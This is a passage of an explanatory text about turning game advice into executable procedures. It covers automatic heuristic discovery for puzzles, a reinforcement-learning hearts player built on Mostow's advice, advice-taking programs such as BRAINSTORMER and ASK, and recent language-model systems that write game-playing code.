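ABSOLVER II applied this search to the Fool's Disk puzzle, which has four concentric disks with eight numbers around each. The player turns the disks until the numbers along each of the eight radii add up to twelve. There are 8⁴ = 4,096 ways to set the disks. The program looked for pairs of radii whose sums would make different turns of a disk equivalent, and opposite radii scored highest.

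If every radius adds up to 12, every diameter must add up to 24. Turning a disk halfway round swaps the numbers at the ends of each diameter without changing their sum, so only four positions of each disk matter, which leaves 4⁴ = 256 settings. The program then combined perpendicular diameters, which must add up to 48 together. A quarter turn doesn't change this sum, so only 2⁴ = 16 settings remain. A search can use these easier problems to reject a partly completed arrangement, because if the diameters can't all add up to 24, the radii can't all add up to 12. ABSOLVER II examined about 2.7 per cent, or seven, of the 256 simplifications available to it before it found this heuristic.

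### The thirteen problems

Prieditis tried ABSOLVER II on thirteen kinds of problem and reported effective heuristics for six. Eight of the heuristics were new, and he counted five of those as effective.

| Problem | What the new heuristic measures | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rubik's Cube | Moves to place the centre pieces, plus moves to place the corners | About 100 million times faster than the expected time for exhaustive search, on long solutions |
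| Moving boxes between rooms | The number of rooms each box must pass through | 267 times fewer positions than exhaustive search |
| Fool's Disk | Whether the diameters can reach the right sums | 45 times fewer positions than exhaustive search |
| Instant Insanity, a puzzle with four coloured cubes | Whether the combined colours of opposite sides can work | 2.6 times fewer positions than exhaustive search |
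| Eight Puzzle | Moves to get the tiles into the right columns, plus moves to get them into the right rows | 1.8 times fewer positions than a refined version of the Manhattan distance |

The Rubik's Cube result is the most impressive. Prieditis describes the heuristic as the first known nontrivial admissible one for the cube, and the program found it after exploring a tiny fraction of the possible simplifications. Some of the heuristic's speed came from precomputed tables of distances. The Eight Puzzle heuristic also depended on such a table, and without it did worse than the refined Manhattan distance.

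The count of effective heuristics is slightly high because it includes the one for Instant Insanity. Prieditis defines "effective" as roughly a tenfold speedup or more over exhaustive search, and this heuristic falls well short of that when measured by the number of positions examined. Without it, the program succeeded on five of the thirteen problems, with four new heuristics.

Some of the failures had specific causes. For the travelling salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest tour of a set of cities, ABSOLVER II found a weaker heuristic than one already known because nobody had programmed the speedup that the better one required. In a signal-routing problem, it dropped a relation that mattered too much. For three others, including placing eight queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another, every simplification that the program could speed up lost too much detail. Prieditis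 had also failed to find a good heuristic for these three by hand.

*Generating Effective Admissible Heuristics by Abstraction and Reconstitution* (Prieditis and Janakiraman, 1993) addressed this loss of accuracy by putting some of the detail back after solving the simplified problem. The method kept the guarantee, and in tests on project scheduling it improved a heuristic that was already good.

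### What full automation required

ABSOLVER II could choose its transformations without a person because its task left out much of what made hearts advice difficult. Each problem's description gave the possible moves and a test for the goal, and there were no hidden cards or opponents. The program only had to supply an estimate to a search method that already worked, not invent a way of playing. A poor estimate made the search slower but didn't make the solution longer, whereas a hearts player who follows a poor approximation takes points.

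Insisting on the guarantee also excluded any approximation that is usually right but occasionally too high, a kind card players make all the time. Prieditis suggests that giving up the guarantee may be the only way to discover and compute certain heuristics with reasonable effort.

People still had work to do before and after the automatic part. The user had to test whether a heuristic worked well, since ABSOLVER II stopped at the first one it could speed up and couldn't predict how well that heuristic would perform. A person also decided when to prepare a table of distances and wrote the problem description, which could determine what the program found. ABSOLVER II produced the Manhattan distance from one formulation of the Eight Puzzle and the heuristic about rows and columns from another.

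## What happened when the finished procedures played hearts

Hearts advice can be tested by playing by it and counting the points, just as Prieditis could judge a puzzle heuristic by counting the positions a search examined with its help. Fürnkranz and colleagues did this in a project first described in *Learning to Make Good Use of Operational Advice* (Pfahringer, Kaindl and colleagues, 1999). They put the thesis's eleven operational pieces of advice into a program for three-player hearts, which learned how much weight to give each piece.

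### The eleven pieces

Six of the pieces select cards to play. The other five work out a fact about the game.

| Piece of advice | Kind | What it computes |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid taking points (search) | Selects cards | Cards that are certain to avoid points in the current trick |
| Avoid taking points (low card) | Selects cards | If the trick has points, cards lower than the highest so far |
| Flush the queen | Selects cards | When leading, any spade, as long as the queen of spades is not out |
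| Safely flush the queen | Selects cards | The same, but only spades below the queen |
| Get the lead | Selects cards | Cards that take the current trick |
| Get void | Selects cards | Cards of a suit the player wants to run out of |
| Queen out | Describes the game | Whether the queen of spades is in the player's hand or already played |
| Opponent void (distribution) | Describes the game | Whether every card of a suit is in the player's hand or already played |
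| Opponent void (past behaviour), two pieces | Describes the game | Whether an opponent has failed to follow a suit |
| Count cards out | Describes the game | How many cards of each suit are already out |

"Get void" doesn't specify a suit, so Fürnkranz and colleagues split it into four procedures, one for each suit. That brought the total to nine card-selecting procedures. The five descriptive pieces, applied to every suit and both opponents, gave thirteen yes-or-no facts and four card counts.

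### When the pieces disagree

Suppose the last of three players holds the four, ten and king of hearts, and the seven and jack of hearts are on the table. Both versions of "avoid taking points" select the four and the ten, while "get the lead" selects the king. A person would know that the lead isn't worth taking three points here, but that it might be worth taking in a trick without points if he wanted to lead a spade next. FOO's results don't determine which piece of advice to follow.

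The selections can also overlap. For example, "flush the queen" selects every spade that "safely flush the queen" selects. The descriptive pieces can't settle such cases by themselves because they don't recommend a card.

The simplest remedy in the study is the voting player. It gives each legal card one vote for every procedure that selects it, then plays a card with the most votes, breaking ties at random. In the example, the four and the ten get two votes each and the king gets one, so the program plays the four or the ten.

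Because all votes count equally, the "get void" procedures never change the voting player's choice. Whenever the player leads or is void in the suit led, each procedure selects all the legal cards of its suit, so together they give every legal card exactly one vote.

The advice about flushing the queen causes more trouble, because both procedures select low spades even when the player holds the queen. The voting player will then usually lead one, leaving its queen less protected. "Queen out" would reveal the problem, but the voting player cannot use facts about the game.

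### Learning the weights

The learning player replaces the equal votes with weights that depend on the descriptive pieces. For each card, it adds up the weights of the procedures that select it, then plays a card with the highest total. If all the weights are equal, it plays exactly like the voting player.

Each weight estimates how well the game will turn out if the player follows that procedure in that situation, on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). After each trick, the program adjusts the weights of the procedures that selected the card it played, and leaves the others alone:

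```
w_i(t)  ←  w_i(t) + α [ w_i(t+1) − w_i(t) ]
```

`w_i(t)` is the weight of procedure `i` at trick `t`, and `α` is the size of the adjustment, which Fürnkranz and colleagues set to 0.1. The rule moves the old estimate a tenth of the way towards the estimate for the next trick. If "get the lead" has a weight of 0.50 in one situation and 0.70 in the next, the first weight becomes 0.52. After the last trick, the program has no later estimate, so it uses its actual score for the game, converted to the same scale. Over many games, the effect of the final scores spreads back to the earlier tricks. This is a simple form of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards instead of examples of correct play.

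One version of the learner stores its weights in a table. It describes a situation by nine yes-or-no facts: whether each of the two opponents is void in each of the four suits, and whether the queen is out or in the player's hand. These facts distinguish 2⁹ = 512 situations, and the table holds an estimate for each of nine procedures in each situation, or 4,608 estimates in all. Fürnkranz and colleagues left out the card counts to keep the table small. Each of the four counts can take fourteen values, so including them could have made the table up to 14⁴ = 38,416 times as large.

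Even with the small table, the program can correct the mistake with the queen of spades. If "queen out" is true and "flush the queen" still selects cards, the queen must be in the player's own hand, so the program can learn a low weight for flushing in just those situations. The study reports scores but not the learned weights, so we don't know whether it did.

The other version uses a neural network with seventeen inputs (one for each fact or count), thirteen hidden units, and nine outputs for the weights. After every trick, one training step moves its outputs towards the weights it predicts for the next trick. The network can include the card counts because it doesn't need a separate entry for every combination. What it learns in one situation also affects the weights it outputs in similar ones.

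In preliminary experiments, adding up the procedures' weights worked better than following the single procedure with the highest weight. Following the highest weight should work best if a weight really predicts the final score, but Fürnkranz and colleagues think these estimates are too uncertain for the program to rely on only one. Their learning rule still treats each procedure as if it alone had chosen the card, and they left this mismatch for later work.

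### The three tournaments

For the main test, three neural-network learners started with different random weights and trained by playing against each other. Fürnkranz and colleagues then froze the weights and entered each learner in a separate tournament of 100,000 games against the voting player and a player that chose legal cards at random. The opponents swapped seats halfway through because sitting just before or after a weak player can make a significant difference.

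The table gives the average points per game, where fewer is better.

| Player | First tournament | Second tournament | Third tournament | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner | 3.86 | 3.45 | 3.59 | 3.63 |
| Voting player | 4.17 | 4.36 | 4.26 | 4.26 |
| Random player | 6.90 | 7.22 | 6.97 | 7.03 |

Three equally good players would have taken about five points each. The voting player did much better than that without any learning. On average it took 2.77 fewer points than the random player, and the learner took another 0.63 fewer. So the advice, with equal votes, accounted for about four fifths of the learner's advantage over the random player.

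This division is rough because the players share out the same points, so one player's improvement makes the others' scores worse. The last fifth isn't purely the effect of better weights, because the learner also had the five descriptive pieces, which the voting player couldn't use. A learner with one fixed weight for each procedure in all situations would have separated the two effects, but the study didn't include one. It also didn't test the pieces one at a time, so the scores don't show how much either version of "avoid taking points" contributed.

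The learner beat the voting player by an average of 0.31, 0.91 and 0.67 points in the three tournaments. Over 100,000 games, luck in the deal should change an average by only a few hundredths of a point, so the advantage is too large to be luck. Its size depended heavily on how training went, since the best learner's average was 0.41 points lower than the worst one's.

### Why the learning levelled off

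The table version's progress was clearest when it trained against two random players. It started out playing identically to the voting player, but after 1,000 games it was worse. It improved over the next several thousand games and peaked at about 10,000. The neural network learned more slowly and reached a slightly better peak. In some experiments it then got a little worse, for reasons Fürnkranz and colleagues couldn't explain.

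The learners reached almost the same level in several different training arrangements. Fürnkranz and colleagues take this as evidence that the advice limited how far the learners could improve. The lack of advice about the jack of diamonds could have had this effect. Capturing the jack improves a player's score, but none of the seventeen inputs indicates whether it is in the current trick. The program could learn that "get the lead" was useful in some broad kind of situation, but not that it was useful because the jack was on the table. The scoring also included shooting the moon, but there was no advice on how to do it or how to stop an opponent from doing it.

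The opponents were weak as well. One played at random, and the other used the same advice as the learner. In a test against two identical voting players, the one that played after the learner did substantially worse than the one that played before it. The learner had apparently found mistakes it could exploit from its seat, and this part of its advantage might disappear against other opponents.

The tournaments also tested FOO's results only as Fürnkranz and colleagues implemented them. The researchers had to decide when "get void" applied, for example, and a different decision could have changed the scores. They were not trying to build a strong hearts player, and deliberately kept to Mostow's advice and default learning settings.

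### How strong was this play?

Later hearts programs allow a rough, indirect comparison. None of the tests described below included the Fürnkranz learner, and all used four players.

Sturtevant and White, in *Learning To Play Hearts* (2006), wrote that the learner showed "only minor improvement" over the advice it started from. This slightly understates the result for the best of the three, which took about a fifth fewer points than the voting player. But the advice was a low starting point, and their own program shows that a learner with a richer description of the game could do much better.

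One hearts program was built from combinations of up to four simple facts about a deal, such as whether a player is void in diamonds. For the queen of spades, 60 facts produced more than half a million combinations. The finished program used the 12,000 most useful combinations for avoiding the queen and the hearts. It beat a strong search program by about one point per hand in a version of the game without shooting the moon.

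The best sign that the program would avoid the queen was that it had the lead and one spade below the queen, and the opponent with the queen had no other spade. Leading the spade then forces the queen onto another player, which is what "safely flush the queen" is meant to achieve. The program learned this from play, without advice. But it trained with all the hands visible, and in real games it would have had to guess the hidden cards by sampling possible deals.

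The search program it beat came from Sturtevant's earlier research. In a 90-game match in 2003, Sturtevant's program averaged 5.16 points per hand against 6.98 for three copies of a commercial program, Hearts Deluxe. Sturtevant and White still considered their search program weaker than human players, mainly because it could not stop opponents from shooting the moon.

Demirdöver, Baykal and Alpaslan (2022), in *Learning to play an imperfect information card game using reinforcement learning*, measured how much that weakness can affect results. They tested three copies of their program at a time against one human playing hearts on a mobile app. Without the rule about shooting the moon, each copy won 26.1 per cent of the games and the human won 21.7 per cent. When the rule was restored, copies with no training for it won only 19 per cent each, and the human won about 43 per cent. Separate training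 in shooting the moon raised each copy's share to 23.3 per cent, still below the human's 30 per cent. A player relying on Mostow's eleven pieces would have the same weakness, and its play was weaker to begin with.

Simple rules can still do well against modest opposition. Students at Carleton College built a player whose only rule was to play the highest card below the trick's current high card. Nwike, Lefevers-Scott and Boyle call it "very strong" in *AI approaches*. The rule is close to the low-card procedure but favors getting rid of high cards. World of Card Games' *When AI Learned to Play Hearts* (2025) reports that it did better than the students' tree search, which had three seconds per move. The students' best player followed about twenty rules from research into good play, including advice on creating voids, and won more than half of its games.

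The strongest recent players learned without any advice. In *Transformer Based Planning in the Observation Space*, Rebstock, Solinas and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network on four million games of random play, then had it learn from its own games for ten rounds. They compared it with xinxin, Sturtevant's search program, which had been the best hearts player until then. When the network didn't search ahead, it took 0.95 fewer points per hand than xinxin, and when it did, it took 1.74 fewer. Rebstock and colleagues call even the smaller margin extremely large, because it would add up to about 19 points over a full game to 100. By that standard, the 0.63 points that learning added to Mostow's advice were a respectable gain for a weak player.

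In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) returned to explicit rules, using a language model to write them as code from the rules of the game. The system revised the code repeatedly and kept the versions that played well. Against xinxin at its easiest setting, the resulting players scored between 51 and 66 per cent in two of five runs and between 21 and 33 per cent in the other three, with 50 per cent being an even match. Li and colleagues attribute the two good results to strong rules for avoiding penalty cards. Adding a search to the rules did not improve results overall.

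## How far the advice was from the behaviour it asked for

A hearts player can do badly because a procedure carried out the advice poorly, or because it carried out the advice well in a position where the advice was wrong. Scores alone don't distinguish these causes. Shooting the moon helps separate them, because a player who is close to taking every point should try to take the rest, so a procedure that correctly follows "avoid taking points" will play badly there.

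### The king or the four

Eleven tricks of a four-player game are over. One player has taken every point so far: the queen of spades and ten hearts. He has two cards left, the king and the four of hearts, and an opponent leads the nine of hearts. Those three hearts and the ten he has taken make all thirteen, so he knows that nobody else has one.

If he plays the king, he wins the trick and leads the four on the last trick, where nobody can beat it. He then has all 26 points, so under the usual scoring he gets zero and each opponent gets 26. If he plays the four, the nine beats it, and he throws his king on the last trick and finishes with 23 points.

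Both of Mostow's procedures choose the four. The low-card rule applies because the player must follow suit and the trick has points, and the four is low by any definition. The search for safe cards keeps the four and rejects the king. No adviser who saw this hand would want the four, but the derivation isn't at fault. Before making any approximations, FOO had already reached "do not win a trick that has points", which also forbids the king.

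Some of the obvious repairs to the encoded advice don't help:

| What the person encodes | What this player should do |
|---|---|
| Avoid taking points during this trick | Play the four |
| Avoid taking points during the whole hand | Either, since he has already taken some |
| Take cards worth as few points as possible during the whole hand | Play the four, because 23 is less than 26 |
| Finish with the lowest possible score | Play the king, if the definitions include shooting the moon |

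Mostow's rules of hearts included shooting the moon, but that alone would not have changed the derivation. Unfolding brings in only the definitions of terms that occur in the expression, and "avoid taking points" doesn't mention the score.

### Steps, knowledge, choices and accuracy

Some of FOO's derivations had more than 100 steps, which suggests that the advice was far from anything a player could do. But the number of steps depends on how much each rule does. Earlier, FOO took about seven small steps to get from a statement about matching cards to "I win and the trick has points", and a programmer could have written one rule to replace them.

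Step counts are still partly informative despite this objection. If FOO's rules were replaced with coarser ones, each doing in one step what took at most *k* steps before, a shortest derivation of *n* steps would still need at least *n*/*k*. With *k* = 5, a derivation of 100 steps would need at least 20, so it would remain longer than one that originally took five, but it might become shorter than one that originally took 60. Only large differences in step count are therefore meaningful, and only if the rules don't become too coarse.

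There is no natural limit on *k*, though. With a rule that turned "avoid taking points" straight into "play a low card", the derivation would take one step. However the steps are grouped, the result depends on the same information about hearts, including the fact that the highest card of the suit led wins the trick.

Even with a fixed set of rules, the number of steps in a derivation doesn't measure whether the resulting procedure is good. Advice to take points is about as far from being executable as advice to avoid them, because its derivation would be nearly the same, with one `not` fewer. The resulting procedure, however, would choose the king.

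Counting the knowledge added to the advice is more informative. The reconstructed low-card derivation uses about seven definitions, including those of a trick, its winner and the point cards. A beginner would also need to know these things to follow the advice, so the count measures knowledge that any listener has to supply. However, it includes only the facts that a derivation used. The player with the king goes wrong because of a fact that the derivation left out, and nobody can count that fact without already knowing which card he should have played.

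The number of choices a person made depends heavily on the program. BAR cut the alternatives a thousandfold, although neither hearts nor the advice had changed. A better measure would count only the choices that can change which card is played. In this position, the card is the same whether the person guided FOO towards the low-card rule or the search. The choice that matters is what to write in the first line, before FOO applies any rules.

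The loss of accuracy is easier to interpret because it concerns what the player does. A researcher could estimate it by dealing many hands, working out what the encoded advice requires with all the cards visible, and counting how often FOO's rule selects something else. In the position with the king, this loss is zero because nothing relevant is hidden. The exact advice and the approximate rule both select the four, but the player still finishes 23 points worse off than he needed to.

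So accuracy in this sense measures only how closely the procedure matches the encoded advice. Mostow and Hayes-Roth defined operationalization as starting from a well-defined expression, which excludes any difference between that expression and what the adviser wanted. To measure that difference, the researcher would have to compare the cards the procedure plays with the ones the adviser would choose after seeing each position. That is more work, but it is the only one of these comparisons that would count the four as a mistake.

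### Advice as an answer to a need

Jones argued that a program like FOO models only part of taking advice. He defined advice as information that someone communicates to help an agent make progress on a problem. The agent has to turn the advice into something it can do, as FOO did, but also has to work out how the advice applies to its current problem and infer what the adviser left out.

FOO built its problem solver from the advice, so when the advice arrived it was not yet working on a problem where it could get stuck and need help. A person playing hearts is unsure about particular things, such as whether to get rid of a high club or who holds the queen of spades, and useful advice settles one of them. Jones concluded that an advice taker should record what it needs to know as each need arises, in a form that lets it find the relevant need when advice comes.

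Some programs of the time did apply advice to the problem they were working on. SOAR, for instance, could accept advice about which step to take next. Jones objected that these programs made the task too easy, because the advice arrived as soon as the program needed it and came with detailed instructions for using it. A real adviser can't be on hand every time a program gets stuck, and shouldn't have to learn how the program works inside.

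His other objection is that FOO had no way to bridge the gap between the literal advice and information it could use. A speaker normally gives only enough information for the listener to reconstruct the rest from the context, and may also misjudge what the listener needs. Human listeners expect to have to fill in what is missing.

An experienced player who tells a beginner to "avoid taking points", for example, leaves out "unless you can take them all", because the exception seldom matters and would confuse the beginner. A listener who knows the scoring can supply the exception himself, since he understands that the adviser wants him to finish with a low score.

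The criticism is a little unfair to the larger project behind FOO. People often give general advice before a game starts, when no particular difficulty has come up. The RAND group also planned for mistakes. In *Advice-Taking and Knowledge Refinement*, unwelcome results prompt someone to find and repair the fault. Here the unwelcome result would be a score of 23, and the repair would require noticing that the king would have led to a score of zero.

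### How BRAINSTORMER filled in the gaps

Jones's own program, BRAINSTORMER, suggested plans for dealing with terrorist crises. It took its advice as proverbs, which omit every detail of the problem at hand. The program consisted of a planner and an "adapter" that interpreted the advice.

The planner first worked alone until it could make no more progress. Whenever it failed to find information in memory, it stored a query and a procedure for using the answer. A user entered a proverb only after the planner was stuck. The adapter then tried to turn the proverb into an answer to one of the queries, so that the planner could continue from where that query had come up.

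One of Jones's examples concerns a hostage-taking by members of the Palestine Liberation Organization. The planner had to find ways to prevent similar crises, and it had stored queries for explanations of the hostage-taking, the killing of one hostage, and the crisis as a whole. The user entered the proverb "he who has suffered more than is fitting will do more than is lawful". The adapter translated this to mean that someone committed an illegal act because they were suffering. This explanation could answer any of the three queries. The adapter chose the one about the whole crisis because its answer would cover the others.

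The proverb didn't establish that these particular people were suffering, or that their suffering was why they had acted. For the first claim, the adapter found a standard explanation in its memory that referred to poor living conditions in refugee camps. It then assumed that the user meant to assert the second. This gave the planner the explanation it had lacked, and it suggested building public housing for the refugees.

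A second proverb, "an old poacher makes the best keeper", matched no query. The adapter translated it as a way to improve a plan of defence, but the planner had not considered any such plan. On the assumption that the user was trying to help, the adapter inferred that she thought such a plan would be useful, and added one. The planner then suggested hiring a former terrorist to defend against terrorism.

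BRAINSTORMER needed a good deal of support to make these inferences. It relied on the assumption that the adviser was helpful, so it could accept a claim without support if that was the only unsupported claim left. It needed a description of its own planner to infer that improving a plan requires an existing plan. The proverbs had to be in a formal vocabulary, much like FOO's advice, and the explanation about refugee camps had to be in memory already. Jones showed that the program could produce such suggestions but did not test whether they were good.

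A hearts program that worked the same way might still play the four. Its query would be about which card to play, and "avoid taking points" answers that directly. The strategies Jones describes add missing details to advice, but none is a way of finding that the advice doesn't apply. Assuming the adviser is helpful could even do harm here, because someone who had seen the player's hand and still told him to avoid points would presumably have a reason. The program would need to take into account that the adviser spoke before the game began.

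### Asking for knowledge the machine can already use

Another way to narrow the gap between advice and behaviour is to have the expert do more of the translation. Gruber (1989), in *Automated Knowledge Acquisition for Strategic Knowledge*, describes ASK, a program that collected knowledge about which action to take next. His main example is diagnosing chest pain. When researchers asked a physician how he chose tests, he named goals such as doing cheap, quick tests first and guarding against dangerous illnesses. To use these goals, a program would need to know which tests served each one, when each was relevant, and what to do when goals conflicted.

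ASK didn't transform such statements. The physician worked through a case with a diagnostic program, which recommended actions at each stage. If he disagreed, he pointed out an action the program should have recommended and one it should not have. He then justified the choice by selecting relevant features of the case on the screen. Each feature was a function or relation the program could already compute, so the justification was operational from the start. ASK turned it into a rule, generalized it to similar cases, and showed the physician the rule's effects so he could approve it.

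In the hearts example, the program would recommend the four, and the adviser would object that it should have recommended the king. He might select "I have taken every point so far" and "nobody can beat my remaining cards" as his reasons. He wouldn't need to anticipate before the game that he might shoot the moon, or to state a general principle with all its exceptions.

But someone has to be watching when the position comes up and give enough reasons. If the adviser selected only "I have taken every point so far", the new rule would also apply to a player who had taken a single heart in the second trick. That player would start collecting points with little chance of getting them all.

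The method also requires a language that can express everything relevant. Gruber calls this "representational adequacy" and says that eliciting knowledge in executable form replaces the problem of operationalization with the assumption that the language is adequate. If the program had no feature for "I have taken every point so far", the expert would have to define one. Gruber acknowledges that defining new terms is itself operationalization, so the expert would then be doing that work.

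The expert must also understand what the program will do with an answer. TEIRESIAS, an earlier program for acquiring expert knowledge, paraphrased its rules in English, but users still had to understand that it reasoned backwards from possible conclusions to the evidence for them. Tools designed for one task can hide more of how the program works. OPAL collected cancer treatment plans through forms that resembled the paper ones physicians already used, and physicians with little computing experience used it successfully. However, it could handle only that kind of plan. ASK was more flexible, but could acquire only strategies that proposed, ruled out or preferred actions based on features available at the time.

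### Language models that write the code

Since 2025, researchers have used language models to do much of what FOO's user did by hand. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the rules of a game in English and records of five games. The model wrote a Python program that determined the legal moves, the effect of each move and the final payoffs. For games with hidden information, it also wrote a function to estimate the hidden events. A standard search method then used the code to choose moves.

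This covers the translation from English and the domain definitions, both of which a person had to supply for FOO. The researchers tested whether the code reproduced the recorded games, and they returned any errors to the model for correction. They also replayed each guess about hidden cards to see whether it led to what the player had observed. A match shows that the guess is possible, but not that it is likely. The model could also write functions that estimated how good a position was. There were no correct answers to test these against, so the researchers chose among them by tournament.

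In nine of ten games, the resulting players matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro when it chose moves directly. Gin rummy was the hardest game to encode because its scoring has several stages. After 500 calls to the model, the code for it reproduced only about three quarters of the test moves, and the function for guessing hidden events was right only a little over half the time.

None of these players received advice. The closest modern counterpart to FOO is a system for Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. Experienced players agree beforehand on what the hints mean. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave language models these conventions in writing, with worked examples, and up to two hours to write a program that followed them. The models could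 run and revise their programs but took no part in the final evaluation games.

The researchers then paired the programs with a bot that no model had seen during development and that followed the same conventions. With this partner, programs by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 14.87 points out of 25 without the written conventions and 20.25 with them, close to the 21.05 that the bot scored with a copy of itself. The model had turned written instructions into a procedure for playing with hidden cards without anyone choosing the steps for it.

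Hidden information still caused some difficulty. Neural networks trained by playing with copies of themselves scored above 24 in that setting, while the best written program scored about 22. Chirra and colleagues suspect it is hard to write code that keeps track of what a long series of hints and plays implies. They also trained a network to imitate the written program while learning from its own games. That network scored nearly 22 when paired with the program, more than the program scored with a copy of itself.

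| Work | With FOO | With the recent systems | How researchers check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating the English | A person | The model | Tests against recorded games, or scores in play |
| Defining the game's concepts | A person | The model, from written rules | Tests against recorded games |
| Choosing steps towards a procedure | A person, later with BAR's help | The model, which writes the procedure directly | Scores in play |
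| Accepting approximations | A person | The model, often with selection by score | Scores in play |
| Deciding what counts as success | A person, in the encoded advice | A person, in the rules and the scoring | Usually nothing |

The last row returns to the choice between the king and the four. If the code included the rule about shooting the moon, a search of the last two tricks would quickly find that playing the king leads to a score of zero. If the rules given to the model omitted it, the search would choose the four, and the code would probably still pass its tests because random players rarely shoot the moon.

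Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, tested this kind of omission in a small chess-like game. If neither side has won after 100 moves, the player with more pieces wins. This rule decided about 2.5 per cent of games between random players but about half of those between competent ones. Aguilar Martín left it out of the written rules and had a GPT-5.4 model write the game's code 20 times, checking each version against 40 random games. The chance that such a sample contains no game decided by the missing rule is:

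```
(1 − 0.0253)^40  =  about 0.36
```

Nine of the 20 versions passed, all with samples in which the rule never appeared. A search program using these nine won 34.5 per cent of its games, counting draws as half, against an opponent using the correct rules. An even match would have been close to 50 per cent. A larger sample would have exposed the error more often, but the models never worked out the rule, even when the examples included its effects.

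Newer models may be better at this. Chirra and colleagues overturned an earlier finding that language models write poor programs for cooperation, partly by using stronger models. In hearts, a model would probably supply the rule about shooting the moon from its training even if the written rules left it out. It couldn't do that for a newly invented game or for a household's own exceptions.

Testing by play helps, because a program that finishes with 23 points instead of zero has a worse average. But the average changes little if the position is rare, and the test also depends on the opponents. Li and colleagues also used automatic checks to stop their programs from looking at hidden cards. In Leduc poker, a small version of the game, adding an evolved function that guessed the opponent's cards made the player easier to exploit. The amount an ideal opponent could win rose from 0.91 to 1.21.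 The function relied on assumptions about how opponents behave that a deceptive opponent could exploit.

A model can also give a vague word a precise meaning without drawing attention to the choice. FOO's finished rule left "low" undefined, so anyone running it had to choose a threshold. A model that turns "play a low card" into code has to choose one too, and the code will run even if the choice is a poor one. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) drew a similar distinction when it had models describe a strategy in words and then code it. It discarded code that failed to run but deliberately kept code with faulty strategic logic.

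Chirra and colleagues required each model to log each revision, along with the idea behind it, the test results and the reason for keeping or rejecting it. A reader can learn from the log why a change stayed in the program, but the log doesn't show how each line of code was derived from the written conventions. With FOO, someone who objected to the four could follow the derivation back to the first line and find that the advice covered only the current trick.
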